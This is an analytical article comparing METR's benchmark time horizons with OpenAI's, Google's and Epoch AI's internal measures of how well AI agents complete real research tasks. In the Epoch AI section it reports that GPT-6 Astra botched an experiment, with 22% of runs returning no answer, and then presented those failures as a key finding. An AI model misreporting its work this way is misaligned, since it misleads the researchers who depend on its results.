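Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). That 54-point gap is much larger than the 11-point gap between the two lengths of task in October.

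Fitting METR's curve to these rates allows a comparison with METR's chart. The fit treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

| | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% figure for October is fairly reliable because it lies inside the range of the data. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 50% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% time horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16.

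Naam's ratios imply an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, close to this rough fit, and about 9 minutes for Google. Naam takes the Google data from the model card (a technical summary) of Gemini 4 Argon.

These numbers seem to conflict with an earlier OpenAI report, from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It said the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be right if the intern sometimes completes such tasks but often fails much shorter ones.

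### Where the factor of 33 comes from

Naam's main comparison converts ECI scores to METR time horizons at 80% success, then divides by the companies' internal figures. The result is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Other numbers in this report can be used to check the OpenAI result.

1. GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166, according to Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.
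2. Ho and colleagues' formula linking capability to time horizon turns that score into a 50% time horizon of about 35 hours.
3. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% one. The same ratio gives GPT-6 Astra an 80% time horizon of 6.4 hours.
4. Dividing 6.4 hours by 12 minutes gives 32.

Naam may have calculated the factor of 33 somewhat differently, but it is clearly not an arithmetic error. For Google, 41 times 9 minutes is also about 6 hours.

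Naam's second comparison gives much larger ratios. It puts the time horizon of the best models on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This comparison is hard to reproduce, because the highest ECI at that date, 162.5, converts to about 21 hours at 50% success and less than 4 hours at 80%. If the 26.7 hours is a 50% time horizon, comparing it with an 80% figure makes the gap look several times too large. The ratios of 33 and 41 from the first comparison are a better basis for debate.

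### Three objections

Naam lists three objections that readers raised. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure for linking the two kinds of data, because it covers mathematics and science as well as programming. GPT-6 Astra is relatively weak at software engineering, and Lee gives it 164 on Epoch AI's specialized index for that field. A two-point difference corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in time horizon, so using this score would lower the ratio from 33 to about 25.

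The gap also appears without the ECI. METR directly measured a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, close to the 35 hours that the formula gives. METR's figure is about 18 times OpenAI's internal 50% time horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. The formula therefore doesn't explain the gap, though the gap is smaller at 50% success than at 80%.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' internal data would understate what the best AI can do. Such a lead might explain part of the gap in comparisons with the best models, but not a gap between GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results and the work of OpenAI's agents inside OpenAI. Whether Anthropic has a smaller gap is unknown. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that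 Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings, and the figure doesn't show how often it succeeds at tasks of a given length. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to use data the agent has no permission to read. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them, but they remain in a record of ordinary work. If a share u of the tasks is impossible, an agent can succeed on at most 1 − u of them, so at u = 20% no agent can reach an 80% time horizon.

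If a share u of the tasks is impossible, dividing OpenAI's October success rates by 1 − u gives the success rates on the possible tasks. The table shows the fit for several values of u, on the assumption that impossible tasks are equally common at both lengths.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
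| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 45% | 8.1 hours | 3.3 hours |

If a modest share of the tasks were impossible, the 80% time horizon would double. But even if 45% were impossible, which is hard to believe since researchers bothered to delegate them, the horizon would be about half of the 6.4 hours predicted from the benchmarks.

### Two different kinds of hour

METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently, which is the larger problem with the comparison. METR times people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's figures presumably refer to its own researchers, who know the code and the people who wrote it. The same fix could therefore count as two hours of work in METR's data and 20 minutes in OpenAI's.

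If OpenAI's researchers were three times as fast at their own tasks as METR's outsiders would be, the gap at 50% success would shrink from a factor of 18 to a factor of 6. If 15% of the tasks were also impossible, it would shrink to a factor of about 4. The threefold speed and the 15% are guesses, but neither is extreme, and together they would account for more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

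The standard of success differs too. METR writes its instructions so that a stranger can follow them, whereas a researcher may type two vague sentences and leave the agent to work out the rest. If the agent then needs one correction, it has failed by OpenAI's measure, though a new employee who needed the same correction would not be considered to have failed. On the other hand, researchers tend to keep the work they expect an agent to botch, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research tasks than on the delegated ones.

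So Naam is right that METR's chart is a poor guide to the length of task a company can hand over to AI, and METR has warned against reading it that way. But most of the factor of 33 could come from differences in what the two sides counted, so it does not measure the error in the chart.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier and more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

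### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of converting between scales by grading AI as it would grade an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that the organization does regularly. The tasks fell into five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find context and use tools, as staff do. Each task had a rubric listing what a human employee's work would have to get right, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

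In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, since a manager would have rejected every output or sent it back. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier items on the list. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

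A small mistake can ruin a piece of research. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed the work.

The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

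A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level at the top of the ECI. This 17-point gap is good evidence that the index misses something, and it gives some support to the idea that Anthropic's models are further ahead in practice than on the charts.

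Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center, but on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch AI is one small organization and its rubric reflects its own habits, so a cluttered graph that failed there might pass at a company with looser standards.

### METR's judgment tasks

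METR added work of this kind to its November 2026 update, alongside the longer tasks used for the new time horizons. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their report that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

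According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. Yet according to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless a test can be above the bar without being useful.

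These results are less precise than a time horizon because they depend on a few experts' opinions and have no unit, so an improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be large or small. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

### Consistency

Real work also requires consistency, which most benchmarks barely test. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, and then must answer each one correctly five times in a row. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, its score would stay at 97%. If it instead had a 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, its score would fall to about 86%, since 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. A benchmark that asks each question once would show 97% in both cases.

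If an agent always fails at the same few jobs, an employer can learn to leave those jobs to people, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check everything it does.

### Why benchmarks run ahead of real work

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a program can grade, and AI companies train their models on the same kind of task, so models get the most training in the work that benchmarks measure best. This is probably why the speedup Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Choosing a research direction is much harder to grade, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good.

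Benchmarks also supply the context needed for a task, while much of what an employee knows is in old conversations or was never written down. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this to limit automation even when AI can do every well-defined task. He expects AI to take over work that people understand well enough to specify, while people do the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize but still essential. He points to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code, but which still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster.

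Agents can be valuable well before they replace a whole job. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, and a researcher needs 15 minutes to give the instructions and check the result. Delegating the task saves 0.46 × 180 − 15 ≈ 68 minutes on average. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to have the best agents for three months.

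Delegating can lose time if the result is hard to check. If checking took two hours instead of 15 minutes, delegating the three-hour task would lose 37 minutes on average. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical papers in October, it withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Researchers at OpenAI complained to interviewers about agents' judgment and about "AI slop", careless output that somebody has to sort through.

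### A lower level and the same trend

Progress on the charts could still be real despite these gaps. If agents' time horizon in real work were always one eighteenth of METR's figure, it would double just as often, but with a fixed delay. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that delay would be 15 months. OpenAI's internal figure of about two hours in October 2026 fits this delay, since it matches the best models on METR's chart in the middle of 2025. Similarly, ErnestScribbler found that changing the assumptions about human times in METR's own data moved the level of the chart far more than its slope.

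Naam disputes that the trends match and argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. OpenAI's success rates support this in part. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long in October. Even without fitting a curve, this shows that the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

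The fitted curves show that the 50% time horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, a doubling time of five months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give 3.8-fold growth over the same period. The 80% time horizon grew by only 30%, a doubling time of about 19 months. If the five-month doubling time held, agents at OpenAI would complete half of week-long tasks by the summer of 2028, but at the 19-month rate they would need about eleven years to complete 80% of them.

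The second date is not very reliable. The change of four percentage points in the success rate that would raise October's 80% time horizon to 36 minutes would also cut its doubling time from 19 months to less than five. Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could easily move the success rate that much in either direction. As people rely more on agents, they may hand over harder work, which would hide progress, or learn to avoid the tasks that agents fail, which would exaggerate it. Giving each new model the same sample of real tasks would remove this uncertainty. Epoch AI's staff tasks come closest to this so far, but their two rounds were only weeks apart. The best score rose from 65% to 82% between rounds, while OpenAI's newest model scored 65%, the same as its predecessor.
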